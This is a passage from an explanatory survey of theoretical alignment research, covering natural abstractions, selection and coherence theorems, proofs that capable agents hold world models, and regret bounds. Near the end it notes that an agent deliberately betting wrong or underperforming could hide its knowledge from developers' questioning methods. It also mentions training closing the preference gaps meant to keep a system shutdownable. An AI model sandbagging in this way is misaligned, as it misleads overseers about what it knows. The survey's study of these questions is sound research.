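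The method involves about a dozen choices, and Kirchner does not claim that all of them are principled, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same under every variation tried. On random passages from the open web, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Kirchner suspects that word positions are the wrong parts to use there, and that grammatical units might work better. This is a practical case of the problem of choosing parts. The number of possible sets of tags doubles with each extra word, so the calculation soon becomes impossible as texts get longer.

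### Whether learners converge

Kirchner's experiment compared tools on the same network and did not test Eisenstat's theorem. Kirchner suggests testing the theorem directly by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best concepts agree as it predicts. Agreement would only show that two sets of concepts extracted from one network match. The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires that different networks' concepts match each other and match people's concepts.

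Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence for this. Researchers have found many representations of human concepts in neural networks, and have successfully merged parts of separately trained networks. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common representations. But networks that learn from human writing and photographs may pick up human concepts because people produced the data, rather than because the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts. The reason may not matter to someone who only wants to interpret today's language models, but it would matter for a later system that learned mostly from its own experiments. Finding human concepts in current models would be weak evidence that such a system would share them.

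Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote the most thorough critique of the programme, *Natural Abstractions*, almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. They reconstructed its claims, formally proved several of its results, including the telephone theorem, and criticised its progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and they doubted that the theory was a good way to find out whether different learners converge.

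Wentworth largely agreed about the missing support. He had assumed that the information surviving over long distances would be simple enough to summarise in a few numbers, because it usually is in physics. He conceded that this claim was too strong and is arguably false in general. The concession is serious because an abstraction that takes billions of numbers to write down would not help anyone understand a network. He agreed less with the criticism of his methods, and defended working from sketches until researchers know the right formal version.

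The 2025 paper answers part of the critique. It contains full proofs, its theorem tolerates errors, and it no longer depends on distance or on latents being simple. But it makes no progress on the question about learners, and few people are working on that question. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

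Wentworth accepts that good performance alone would not make learners converge. In the AXRP interview, he describes a system that encrypts everything it receives and decrypts its decisions before outputting them. Its behaviour could be optimal even though its internals looked like noise. The host, Daniel Filan, recalls that networks can memorise random labels for images of random noise, though this takes them longer than with real pictures. So networks can learn without natural abstractions when they have to, but they seem to learn faster when the data contain some structure.

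Wentworth expects convergence to come from training that favours robust solutions, which still work after small changes to the data or the network's parameters. He and Lorell add that a system with little room for intermediate results should tend to use natural latents, because every latent that mediates between the parts contains at least as much information as a natural latent does. They present this as an intuition and have not proved that any actual training method has this bias.

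## Selection theorems: what training for performance is expected to produce

Whether learners converge on the same concepts depends on what training favours. Evolution keeps the organisms that reproduce, financial markets keep the traders who don't go broke, and machine-learning researchers keep the networks that score well. Nobody designs the insides of a bacterium or a neural network in detail. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a wider research programme to prove which kinds of goal, world model and internal structure these processes favour.

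He frames the question in terms of an agent's type signature, a programming term for the kinds of data a function takes in and returns. For an agent, it covers what the parts are, what passes between them, and how they relate to the cells or weights that make up the agent. A theorem might show that some class of environments favours agents with a single utility function, without specifying what the function rewards.

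Part of the idea came from biology. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* finds sugar. The bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and tumbles in a random new direction when it falls. Biologists say it gathers information and makes decisions, but their mathematical models are large systems of interacting chemicals with nothing labelled as a goal or a belief. Interpretability researchers face the same problem with neural networks. With a good selection theorem, they could know what to expect before they look, such as whether the robot's network should contain one goal or several.

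Wentworth counts some old results as selection theorems, including the Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even money with a 60% chance of winning each time. A gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on each bet, and has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. One who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, which grows it by about 2% per bet in the long run, the highest rate any fixed fraction can achieve. After a few thousand bets, we should therefore expect the rich gamblers to be betting roughly this way, whether or not they were trying to maximise expected log wealth.

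### Going in circles

The best-known selection theorems are coherence theorems. The simplest coherence argument concerns an agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It starts with A and €10, and will pay €1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It trades A for B, B for C, and C for A, which leaves it with A and €7. If it had refused every trade, it would still have A and €10. Its strategy is dominated, which means that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

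*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) gives a version with a mopping robot. The robot prefers a room with polish on the floor, but once the polish is on, it prefers the room without it, so it spends the day polishing and unpolishing one room. A developer comparing prototypes would scrap it and keep one that moves on to the next room.

To have a utility function, an agent without cyclic preferences must also be able to compare every pair of options, either preferring one or being willing to swap them freely. Its options then form a single ranking, and numbers that increase along the ranking are a utility function. Fuller coherence theorems extend this to uncertainty, showing that for agents choosing among bets, any strategy that isn't dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

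Training removes a preference cycle only if the cycle lowers the agent's performance during training. If nobody ever offers to swap C for A, the agent never loses money and there is no pressure on it to change. The argument therefore doesn't show that a well-trained AI system will have a utility function.

The fee also has to count as a loss to the agent. A child who pays to ride a roundabout ends up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks they were cheated, because they wanted the ride. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Selection Theorems*, says that coherence arguments therefore need a further assumption, such as that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. In a market that resource is money, but it is less clear what it would be inside a language model.

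Even where the theorem applies, "equivalent to" refers only to behaviour. The robot that goes round the drain could be following a stored list of moves (up, right, right, down). Following the list maximises expected utility, but the robot neither stores nor calculates a utility function.

If a system repeatedly has chances during training to waste something its score depends on, it should waste less of it over time. Developers could test this prediction by giving successive models the same choices in different orders and counting the cycles in each model's preferences.

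### Committees and markets

Wentworth came to doubt the usual coherence theorems because of financial markets. Reliably extracting money from a market is very hard, so he expected markets to have a utility function and went looking for it. Economists had already shown that, in general, markets don't have one.

But a market's behaviour depends on which of its traders are rich. Suppose one group of traders always keeps three quarters of its wealth in Apple shares and a quarter in Google, another group does the reverse, and together they hold 150 shares of each company. If the groups are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left the first group with five sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases, so no utility function of its holdings can explain both prices.

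In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth treats such a system as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) has a convenient example, in which John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both of them prefer the new one:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
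| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Every change the pair accepts makes both of them happier, so they can never return to a topping they have given up, and nobody can make money by leading them through a circle of trades. But no utility function describes the pair's choices. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function would have to give both toppings the same value. The same goes for anchovy and pepperoni, so all three would need the same value. However, the pair always accepts pepperoni in place of mushroom, which means pepperoni would need a higher value than mushroom.

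*Why Subagents?* shows that a committee of this sort can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. If trained networks are like this, a researcher who searches for the network's goal is wrong to assume it has only one, and a measure such as MEG, which fits one utility function at a time, may describe the network badly.

Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares of MIRI convinced him that John and David could both gain by signing a contract. Under the contract, John sometimes lets mushroom become anchovy, and David sometimes lets anchovy become pepperoni, with the two probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. If this moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, and each of them gains 0.1 on average. The committee has a reason to sign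 such contracts as long as any are available, and once none is left, its preferences fit a utility function. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character N accepts that a system needs more than being impossible to exploit to have a utility function, because it also has to stop passing up free money.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an intuitive argument and lists its weak points. The argument requires John and David to agree about which pizzas they are likely to be offered. It also assumes that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd for a person but less odd for a network whose preferences are set by training. Most economists think that real markets have no single utility function. Either the contracts are harder to arrange than the argument suggests or, as the post points out, somebody could make money by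 arranging them.

The question matters for safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to make it safe to shut down. If further training tends to close those gaps, the system could lose the property its developers were relying on. In a gradual transition, developers could test after each round of training whether the gaps remain.

### When a memory has to be a model

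Other results concern world models. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A regulator here is anything that controls an outcome, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and prove only that its output depends on nothing else. A device that just repeats what it sees would therefore count as a model. They also define success as making the outcome predictable. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a regulator in charge of a city's streets that does nothing,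 yet counts as good because the streets are reliably full of rubbish.

Wentworth's replacement, known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some data and chooses what to store. Later it receives more information and acts using only that and what it stored.

For example, suppose the robot glances at a blurry picture of the room and works out the probability p that the charger is in the right-hand corner. The picture then disappears, and the robot learns the penalty c for making the trip there. Finding the charger is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0, so the robot should go whenever p is greater than c.

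If the trip always costs 0.5, the robot only has to remember whether p was above 0.5. It can store the same thing for a picture that gave 0.6 and one that gave 0.9. But if the cost can be anything between 0 and 1, it might be 0.75, and then the robot should go if p was 0.9 and stay if p was 0.6. For any two different values of p, some possible cost lies between them, so a robot that always chooses correctly has to remember p itself. If it also has to use as little memory as possible, it should remember nothing else about the picture. Its memory then corresponds exactly to its probabilities for where the charger is, and it seems fair to call that a model.

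The general theorem also requires the regulator to act optimally, receive its information in stages, and store as little as possible. The later information must be varied enough that every difference in belief could change the best action. These conditions are strong, since a robot that performs well but not optimally could round p to the nearest tenth and lose very little, and one with plenty of memory could keep the whole picture.

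Some readers wanted to apply the theorem to neural networks immediately. In one reading, the training data are the early information, the weights are the memory, and users' later questions are the new information. Wentworth replied that someone would first have to decide which parts of a network play which role, and that this would vary with the architecture. He expected the approach to work for most architectures but had more promising things to do.

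The theorem also establishes only which information the memory holds, not how the network arranges it, so a probe may be unable to read it, as with natural latents. Richens and others (2025) and Nayebi (2026) have since proved, from different assumptions, that capable agents must have world models.

### Agents and lookup tables

Wentworth and others have also asked when a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, which roughly means that it has a goal and a world model and uses both to choose its actions. Scott Garrabrant posed the question in 2019. Wentworth took it up in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

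The usual counterexample is a lookup table. For the grid with the drain, somebody could write down the best move for each of the six squares and build a robot that only consults the list. It would behave exactly like a robot that plans its route. If somebody then moved the charger, a planner that noticed would change course, while the robot with the list would still go to the old corner. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* uses this difference to explain why structure matters. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, but a system with the structure of an agent will keep behaving like one, which Dovetail regards as the dangerous part.

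The obvious weakness of lookup tables is their size. A maze of 15 by 15 squares, each either open or a wall, can have 2²²⁵ layouts, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. A complete table needs an entry for each, while a program that finds the shortest route in any maze fits on a page. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, written during a fellowship run by Alex Altair, points out that even a cleverly compressed table still grows with the number of entries. So a network of ordinary size that did well in all those mazes could not simply be looking up the answers.

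Even if the network isn't using a lookup table, it might not be planning. It could consist of thousands of shortcuts that happen to cover most mazes, which is much like what Wentworth's critics expect to find when someone tries to retarget a network's search. A lookup table could also have been produced by an agent, since the easiest way to fill in a huge one may be to run a planner and copy its moves.

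Altair led a team on this problem at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in early 2024. The team's report, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, acknowledges that they had neither a theorem nor a conjecture. A conjecture has to be definite enough to be true or false, and they were still trying to work out what kind of object their claim was about. Dovetail's wiki page *Agent structure problem* describes the claim as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

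A strong selection theorem would be valuable to people who test AI systems, though nobody has anything close to one. It might prove, for example, that any network below a certain size that solves 99% of a broad set of mazes must contain a planner. Developers could then run the test, count the weights, and know that the network would probably pursue its goal in mazes unlike any they had tried. Interpretability researchers would know that there was a planner to find.

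### A programme with few theorems

Thomas Kwa, reviewing *Selection Theorems* about two years after it appeared, still thought the post valuable, mainly for the lesson that any argument from coherence must ultimately rest on what gets selected. But he had seen little research on selection theorems since, and no good applications of related work on what kinds of solution training tends to produce. He wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

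Part of the difficulty is finding the right definitions. Modularity looks like an ideal subject for a selection theorem, since Wentworth observes on AXRP that living things are strikingly modular and that researchers have found something similar in neural networks. The standard measure of modularity treats the network as a graph and looks for clusters, which he considers a hack. He would rather measure how information flows between the parts, but doesn't know how. He expects a theorem built on the wrong definition to need many assumptions and prove little.

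Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse, James Bell and Linda Linsefors studied learning algorithms in environments that respond to an agent's probabilities over actions as well as to the action it takes. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Linsefors suggested their paper as an example of a selection theorem, and Wentworth agreed that it definitely was one.

The programme's supporters argue for it mostly on the basis of what such theorems could do. One reviewer, Vika, thought it one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to systems built by machine learning. Another, DragonGod, compared it to the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever the computer or programming language. A selection theorem could likewise still hold after today's network architectures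 are replaced. DragonGod added that it is often easier to prove what happens in the limit of strong optimisation than at any point before it, and that properties of the limit should become more reliable as systems grow.

That is a fair reply to the worry that the theory will go out of date, but it doesn't really answer Kwa, who asked for results. DragonGod also has doubts about the focus on agents and would prefer theorems about whatever optimisation produces, because a language model that has only learned to predict text may not be an agent in the relevant sense.

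Appealing to the limit is also less helpful in a gradual transition, where developers have to make decisions about current systems. Those systems waste some resources, forget things they should remember and fail in some mazes. A theorem is informative about them only if it allows for mistakes and states how much of the predicted structure an imperfect agent must still have.

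## Theorems that capable agents must have world models

In *General agents contain world models* (ICML 2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a selection theorem that allows for agents making mistakes. If an agent is good enough at long sequences of goals, an outsider can work out from its choices how its environment behaves, to within a stated error.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that machines could behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense, without building an internal model. Engineers have since built many capable "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without learning an explicit model. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that can handle enough different goals has learned a world model, even if it was trained with model-free methods.

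Researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues use the term specifically for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

### Goals in sequence

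The theorem applies to a Markov decision process without a utility function. The environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The theorem also assumes that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. The grid with the charger fails this last condition, because the robot can never leave the drain. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which are what worries people who expect a single attempt. We can still use the grid as an example if we add a ramp out of the drain.

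A sub-goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the length of the sequence. A goal can also include alternative sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault, and it has to judge which is more likely to work.

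Two numbers describe the agent's competence, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. This bounds a form of regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what the best policy would have. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's internals or training.

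### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose the developers want to find out how likely the robot is to slip when it drives right from the wet square. The true probability is 0.1, but they can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. They offer it a choice. It can move up first, and then it must slip at most k times in 20 attempts to cross the wet square. Or it can move left first, and then it must slip more than k times. The robot can't influence how often it slips, so all it can do is choose the more likely alternative:

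| k | At most k slips in 20 | More than k slips in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |

A perfect robot moves left when k is 0 or 1, and up when k is 2 or more. It switches at the median number of slips, which is at most one away from the average. The developers divide 2 by 20 to estimate a slip probability of 0.1, without watching any crossings.

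A less competent robot may switch at the wrong k, but it won't be far off. With δ = 0.4, it can choose the 39% option over the 61% one, because 39 is more than 60% of 61. It could then switch at k = 1, and the developers would estimate 0.05. It could not switch at k = 0, because 12 is well below 60% of 88.

In general, if the agent switches at k*, the chance of at most k* slips and the chance of at least k* slips must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). That is 44% for δ = 0.2. The switch therefore can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. By a standard inequality, the distance between k* and the average number of slips in m attempts is at most

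√( mP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) ),

where P is the true probability. Dividing by m gives the error in the estimate. Each attempt uses two sub-goals (get to the square and drive right, then slip or don't), and the opening move uses one, so m attempts need a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. Substituting this gives the main theorem. For every transition, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

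### Which facts an agent can ignore

With δ = 0.2 and n = 51 (25 attempts), the bound is about 0.11 for P = 0.5, so the agent must have a fairly accurate estimate of the probability of anything that happens about half the time. For P = 0.01 the bound is about 0.022, more than twice the probability itself, so the agent need not know that such an event can happen.

This is because a perfect robot will bet on crossing 25 times without slipping whether slipping is impossible or has any probability up to about 2.7% per attempt. At 1%, for example, it has a 78% chance of winning that bet. To get the bound for a 1% event down to 0.001, the agent would have to be this competent at goals of depth 24,751, or more than 12,000 attempts in a row.

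This is a serious gap for safety, where rare disasters matter. Richens and colleagues note that for any failure rate above zero or any finite depth, there can be unlikely transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn. But even an agent that fails very often must know a lot if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.99, an agent may succeed as little as 1% as often as the best policy. If it achieves at least that rate on all goals of depth 4,001, it must still know a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.11.

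Richens and colleagues prove that if a perfect agent cares only about the immediate outcome, its choices put no limit on any individual transition probability. Suppose an agent has to light a lamp with its next action and can pull either of two levers. If it pulls the left one, an observer learns at most that the left lever is no worse than the right. Both might work every time, or neither might ever work. To be ideal for one-step goals, the agent needs to know only which action is best. Longer goals require it to know more, because it has to compare the odds of different courses of action.

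### Testing the method on small agents

To test this, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in any state. They trained each agent on a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and then queried the agents.

They used simpler bets than the ones in the proof. For the wet square, the robot would choose between slipping once and crossing s times in a row without slipping. With a slip probability of 0.1, a perfect robot prefers the crossings when s is at most 21 (0.9²¹ = 0.109) and the slip when s is 22 or more (0.9²² = 0.098). From this switch, the developers know that P is less than (1 − P)²¹ but at least (1 − P)²², so P is between about 0.099 and 0.103.

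For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 with depth 50 and 0.031 with depth 200. Depths of up to 600 did not reduce it further. For agents with only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155. The error that remained at large depths probably came from inaccuracies in what the agents had learned. A walk of 10,000 steps tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% chance from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average.

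Every agent in the experiment also violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the proved bound was uninformative. The method still recovered the probabilities, because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for using the method on real systems, which will inevitably have some goals they can't handle.

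But the experiment is weak evidence about model-free agents because, according to the paper's appendix, each agent tested learned an explicit model of its environment and planned with it. The test of the questioning algorithm was still fair, since the algorithm had no access to that model. It would be more interesting to question model-free agents and see whether the error still shrinks as they improve.

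### Chance and hidden states

The theorem covers only agents that always respond to the same situation in the same way and can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), by Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail, removes both restrictions. It first allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 0.5, because an agent could otherwise flip a coin for every pair of alternatives and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser, with a bound of about 0.21 instead of 0.11 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and a depth of 51.

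Cifuentes also proves that bets between two simple alternatives, like one slip against 22 clean crossings, are enough. The agent therefore has to be good at far fewer goals. For agents that don't randomise, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

His result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He admits that this is counterintuitive, and his explanation also helps to explain the original theorem. The goals have no deadline, so the robot can reach the wet square 20 times by wandering at random. It only has to think about its first move, where it bets on how often it will slip. The goals in the proof therefore have almost nothing to do with finding one's way around the world. They are closer to a test of whether the agent knows the world's statistics, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that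 does well on them has that knowledge.

He cautions that the result for hidden states might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long, because wandering would no longer be ideal. He also notes that if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world, an agent that observes the same thing in every state can perform perfectly without knowing anything about those states.

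### Averages, bets and memory

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results that he calls selection theorems, after Wentworth's programme. He assumes only that average regret is low, because developers can measure a system's average performance over a set of tasks but hardly ever its worst performance across all possible goals.

His main tool is a calculation about a single bet. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and an agent bets against it with probability w. It wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which falls short of the best possible result by a fraction of 0.6w/0.8, or 0.75w. If its average shortfall on such bets is 5%, it bets the wrong way at most 6.7% of the time. For an event with a probability of 0.51, however, betting the wrong way every time costs less than 4%. In general, the regret is

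w × 4g / (1 + 2g),

where g is the distance between the event's probability and one half. Low regret thus forces an agent to get the clear cases right, but leaves it free on those that are close to a coin flip.

Nayebi combines many such bets to recover the transition probabilities of a fully visible environment from an agent's average performance, even if the agent acts at random to some degree. But relying on average performance weakens the guarantee. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error approaches zero as goals get longer, for any fixed failure rate below 1. In Nayebi's theorem, part of the error bound does not depend on the length of the goals and is always at least as large as the average regret. An agent with an average regret of 5% may fail completely on one goal in twenty, and all of those goals could concern the same danger.

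When part of the world is hidden, Nayebi lets the agent bet on what it will observe if it carries out a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet reveals little about the probabilities, because a perfect agent will bet that a lamp turns green whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. But the developers can also offer a choice between betting on the lamp and entering a lottery with known odds, and see at which odds the agent switches from one to the other. With ten lotteries spread evenly from 5% to 95%, a perfect agent reveals each probability with a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15.

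He also proves that the agent needs a certain kind of memory. For example, two corridors might look identical to the robot, but turning right gives it a 90% chance of finding the charger in one and only a 10% chance in the other. If its memory is the same in both, it has to bet the same way in both, and its regret averages at least 44%. A robot that does better must remember something that tells the corridors apart. Over many such cases, its memory has to separate any two pasts that call for opposite, confident predictions about the future. Such a memory holds much of the information in a belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.

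An agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test, and Nayebi writes that no theorem can force it to make others. This limits what he can prove about whether agents will have similar concepts. He shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and neither remembers more than those bets require, then each one's memory is a relabelling of the other's. This partly answers the question of whether learners converge, but a large neural network has no obvious reason to remember so little.

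Other results in the paper prove less than their names suggest. The modularity result shows that an agent that does well on several separate groups of tasks must remember what each group requires. It doesn't show that the agent's network has a separate part for each group, because a network that mixes everything together would also satisfy the theorem. The main paper contains no experiments.

### A belief state inside a transformer

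Two years earlier, Shai and colleagues had trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from processes with hidden states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that they found something very like a belief state in the residual stream, the activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

One of their processes, called Mess3, switches between three hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the current state can update the probabilities of the three states after every symbol. Because these probabilities add up to 1, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. Different sequences of symbols lead to different points, and together the points form a fractal.

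The researchers recorded the activations of the final layer at every position in every input and looked for a linear map from them to the triangle. They found a flat, two-dimensional slice of the activations that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match tended to be closer when the prediction error was lower.

This is a different kind of evidence from a theorem about behaviour. Nayebi proves that a successful agent's memory must distinguish certain pasts, but the memory could encode them in any way. Shai and colleagues found beliefs that could be read from the network with just a weighted sum of its activations. As with the maze study, a successful readout does not by itself show that the network uses those beliefs. The researchers also knew the fractal in advance, because they had chosen the process. Nobody can calculate the ideal observer's beliefs for the process that produced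 the text on the internet, so it is much harder to know what shape to look for in a large language model.

### What a safety team could do with this

A world model in the sense of these theorems is information that the policy determines. It may not be an identifiable part of the network. Suppose the robot contains only a huge table with the right first move for every goal. The slip probability appears nowhere in the table, but the developers could work it out from the entries for 20 crossings, so the table would count as containing a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

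For interpretability researchers, the theorem is mainly a reason to keep looking for world models inside networks. A network's activations determine its policy, so if the policy determines a world model, the activations must also contain the information needed to reconstruct that model. But a probe may be unable to extract it, as with natural latents.

A team could also skip the network and use the questions directly. This requires no access to the weights, and it avoids a common doubt about whether the knowledge a probe finds was in the network or in the probe. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent in a field they don't understand well, and then use it to check the agent's plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when people would need it most.

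The difficulty is the number of questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 attempts per goal, finding where the agent switches takes up to five questions per probability, so a full model takes about 10,000. For a 15 by 15 grid with four moves, the same calculation gives about a million. Most of those transitions are obviously impossible and could be skipped, but nobody can list the states of a coding assistant's environment.

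So a team would have to choose a few facts that matter, and here Nayebi's lotteries look more practical. The medical AI's past prescriptions, for example, fitted two opposite beliefs about a second drug. Its developers could ask it to choose between betting that treatment B will cure a patient on that drug and entering a lottery with a 50% chance of success. They would learn something about its belief without giving the drug to anyone. Richens and colleagues' result supports a similar use, because their method recovers an agent's own model, true or not, if the agent does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards.

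These inferences depend on the agent trying to do well. Richens and colleagues note that their method can underestimate what an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly. If an agent deliberately bet the wrong way, the method would also underestimate its knowledge, or recover a false model that looks consistent. Low effort can hide knowledge too. In the block-tower tests, language models often didn't use their full ability. The theorems imply that a competent agent has knowledge of its environment, but they give no way to conclude that an agent lacks this knowledge because it fails.

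Researchers are still at an early stage of applying these theorems to language models. Zhu argues that text about events, actions and their consequences can implicitly train a language model to predict what actions lead to. This makes an implicit world model plausible, but the argument concerns training data and gives no bound on error. Nayebi cites a 2026 paper by Khetarpal and colleagues on partial world modelling with language models, and groups it with the results for fully observed environments. A chatbot helping someone with a contract observes far less than its full environment. Developers could run a useful test on existing language-model agents by checking whether their bets in a text game imply the game's true odds, and whether the implied odds become more accurate from one generation of models to the next.

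Even a perfect set of transition probabilities would leave some important questions open. In Nayebi's example, essentially, a hidden coin decides whether a light comes on. Pressing a button makes no difference in one world and reverses the result in the other. The light comes on half the time in both worlds, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the transition probabilities are identical. Suppose nobody presses the button and the light comes on. If somebody had pressed it, the light would still have come on in the first world but not in the second. Questions about harm, such as whether a patient would have lived if the AI had chosen the other treatment, often have this form, and no amount of betting on transition probabilities can answer them.

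## Regret bounds as safety guarantees

Richens and Nayebi assume an agent has low regret and prove what it must know, whereas Vanessa Kosoy wants to prove that an agent's regret will be low. In her learning-theoretic agenda, researchers look for learning algorithms whose regret has a proven upper bound. Under suitable assumptions about the people involved, proving such a bound would also prove alignment.

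In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that experiments are not enough, because without a theory it is very hard to be confident that results will carry over to new domains, scales or architectures. She compares alignment to cryptography, where a security proof reduces the question of whether a system is secure to a list of assumptions that people can check, though it does not protect somebody who uses their birthday as a password.

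### From two buttons to a bound

Suppose a robot has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time the robot presses it and the other gives nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It can press the left button once and switch to the right one if nothing happens. Its total reward will then be at most 1 less than that of a robot that knew which button to press, no matter how long it continues.

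That loss is its regret. For an agent that follows policy π for T steps in environment M,

Reg(π, M) = V*(M) − V(π, M),

where V(π, M) is the total reward the agent can expect and V*(M) is the total for the best policy in that environment. The agent's policy includes its learning, since its next action can depend on everything it has seen so far.

A regret bound is a theorem that Reg(π, M) ≤ f(T) for every environment M in some class. The class here contains two environments, and f(T) = 1. Researchers usually want f to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An agent with such a bound eventually does almost as well, per step, as if it had known from the start which environment it was in. The bound also holds for environments in the class where nobody has tested the agent.

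A weaker version is Bayesian regret, which averages over the class using prior probabilities:

BReg(π) = Σ P(M) Reg(π, M).

Kosoy wants guarantees for individual environments because people live in only one universe. An agent with low Bayesian regret can still do badly in an unlikely environment. But regret is never negative, so if N environments are equally likely and the average regret is b, the regret in any one of them is at most Nb.

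A regret bound is about safety only if the reward expresses what people want. If a recommendation system's reward is the number of clicks, a bound guarantees that it will get nearly as many clicks as possible, which could make it more harmful than a less competent system. The reward also has to give each harm its proper weight. A bound of T^(3/4) allows a total loss of a million over a hundred million steps. If an injury costs the agent as much reward as one wasted step, the bound permits a million injuries. (Kosoy has separate proposals for how an AI system could learn a user's values.)

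### Traps

Now suppose the second button permanently ends all reward, instead of just giving none for that step. The robot also has a safe option that gives a reward of 0.4 per step but no information about the buttons.

If the two buttons are equally likely to be the good one, a robot that guesses immediately gets either T or 0, which averages 0.5T. A robot that always takes the safe option gets 0.4T. Waiting before guessing only lowers the expected total. The best expected total is therefore 0.5T, while a robot that knew which button was good would get T. The expected regret is 0.5T, or 0.5 per step, however long the robot runs.

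A more cautious robot does not solve the problem. If the safe option gave a reward of 0.6, the robot's best policy would be to touch neither button, and its regret would still be 0.4T. Regret compares the robot with an agent that already has information the robot can get only by risking all its future reward, so no algorithm can have a useful regret bound for a class that contains both environments.

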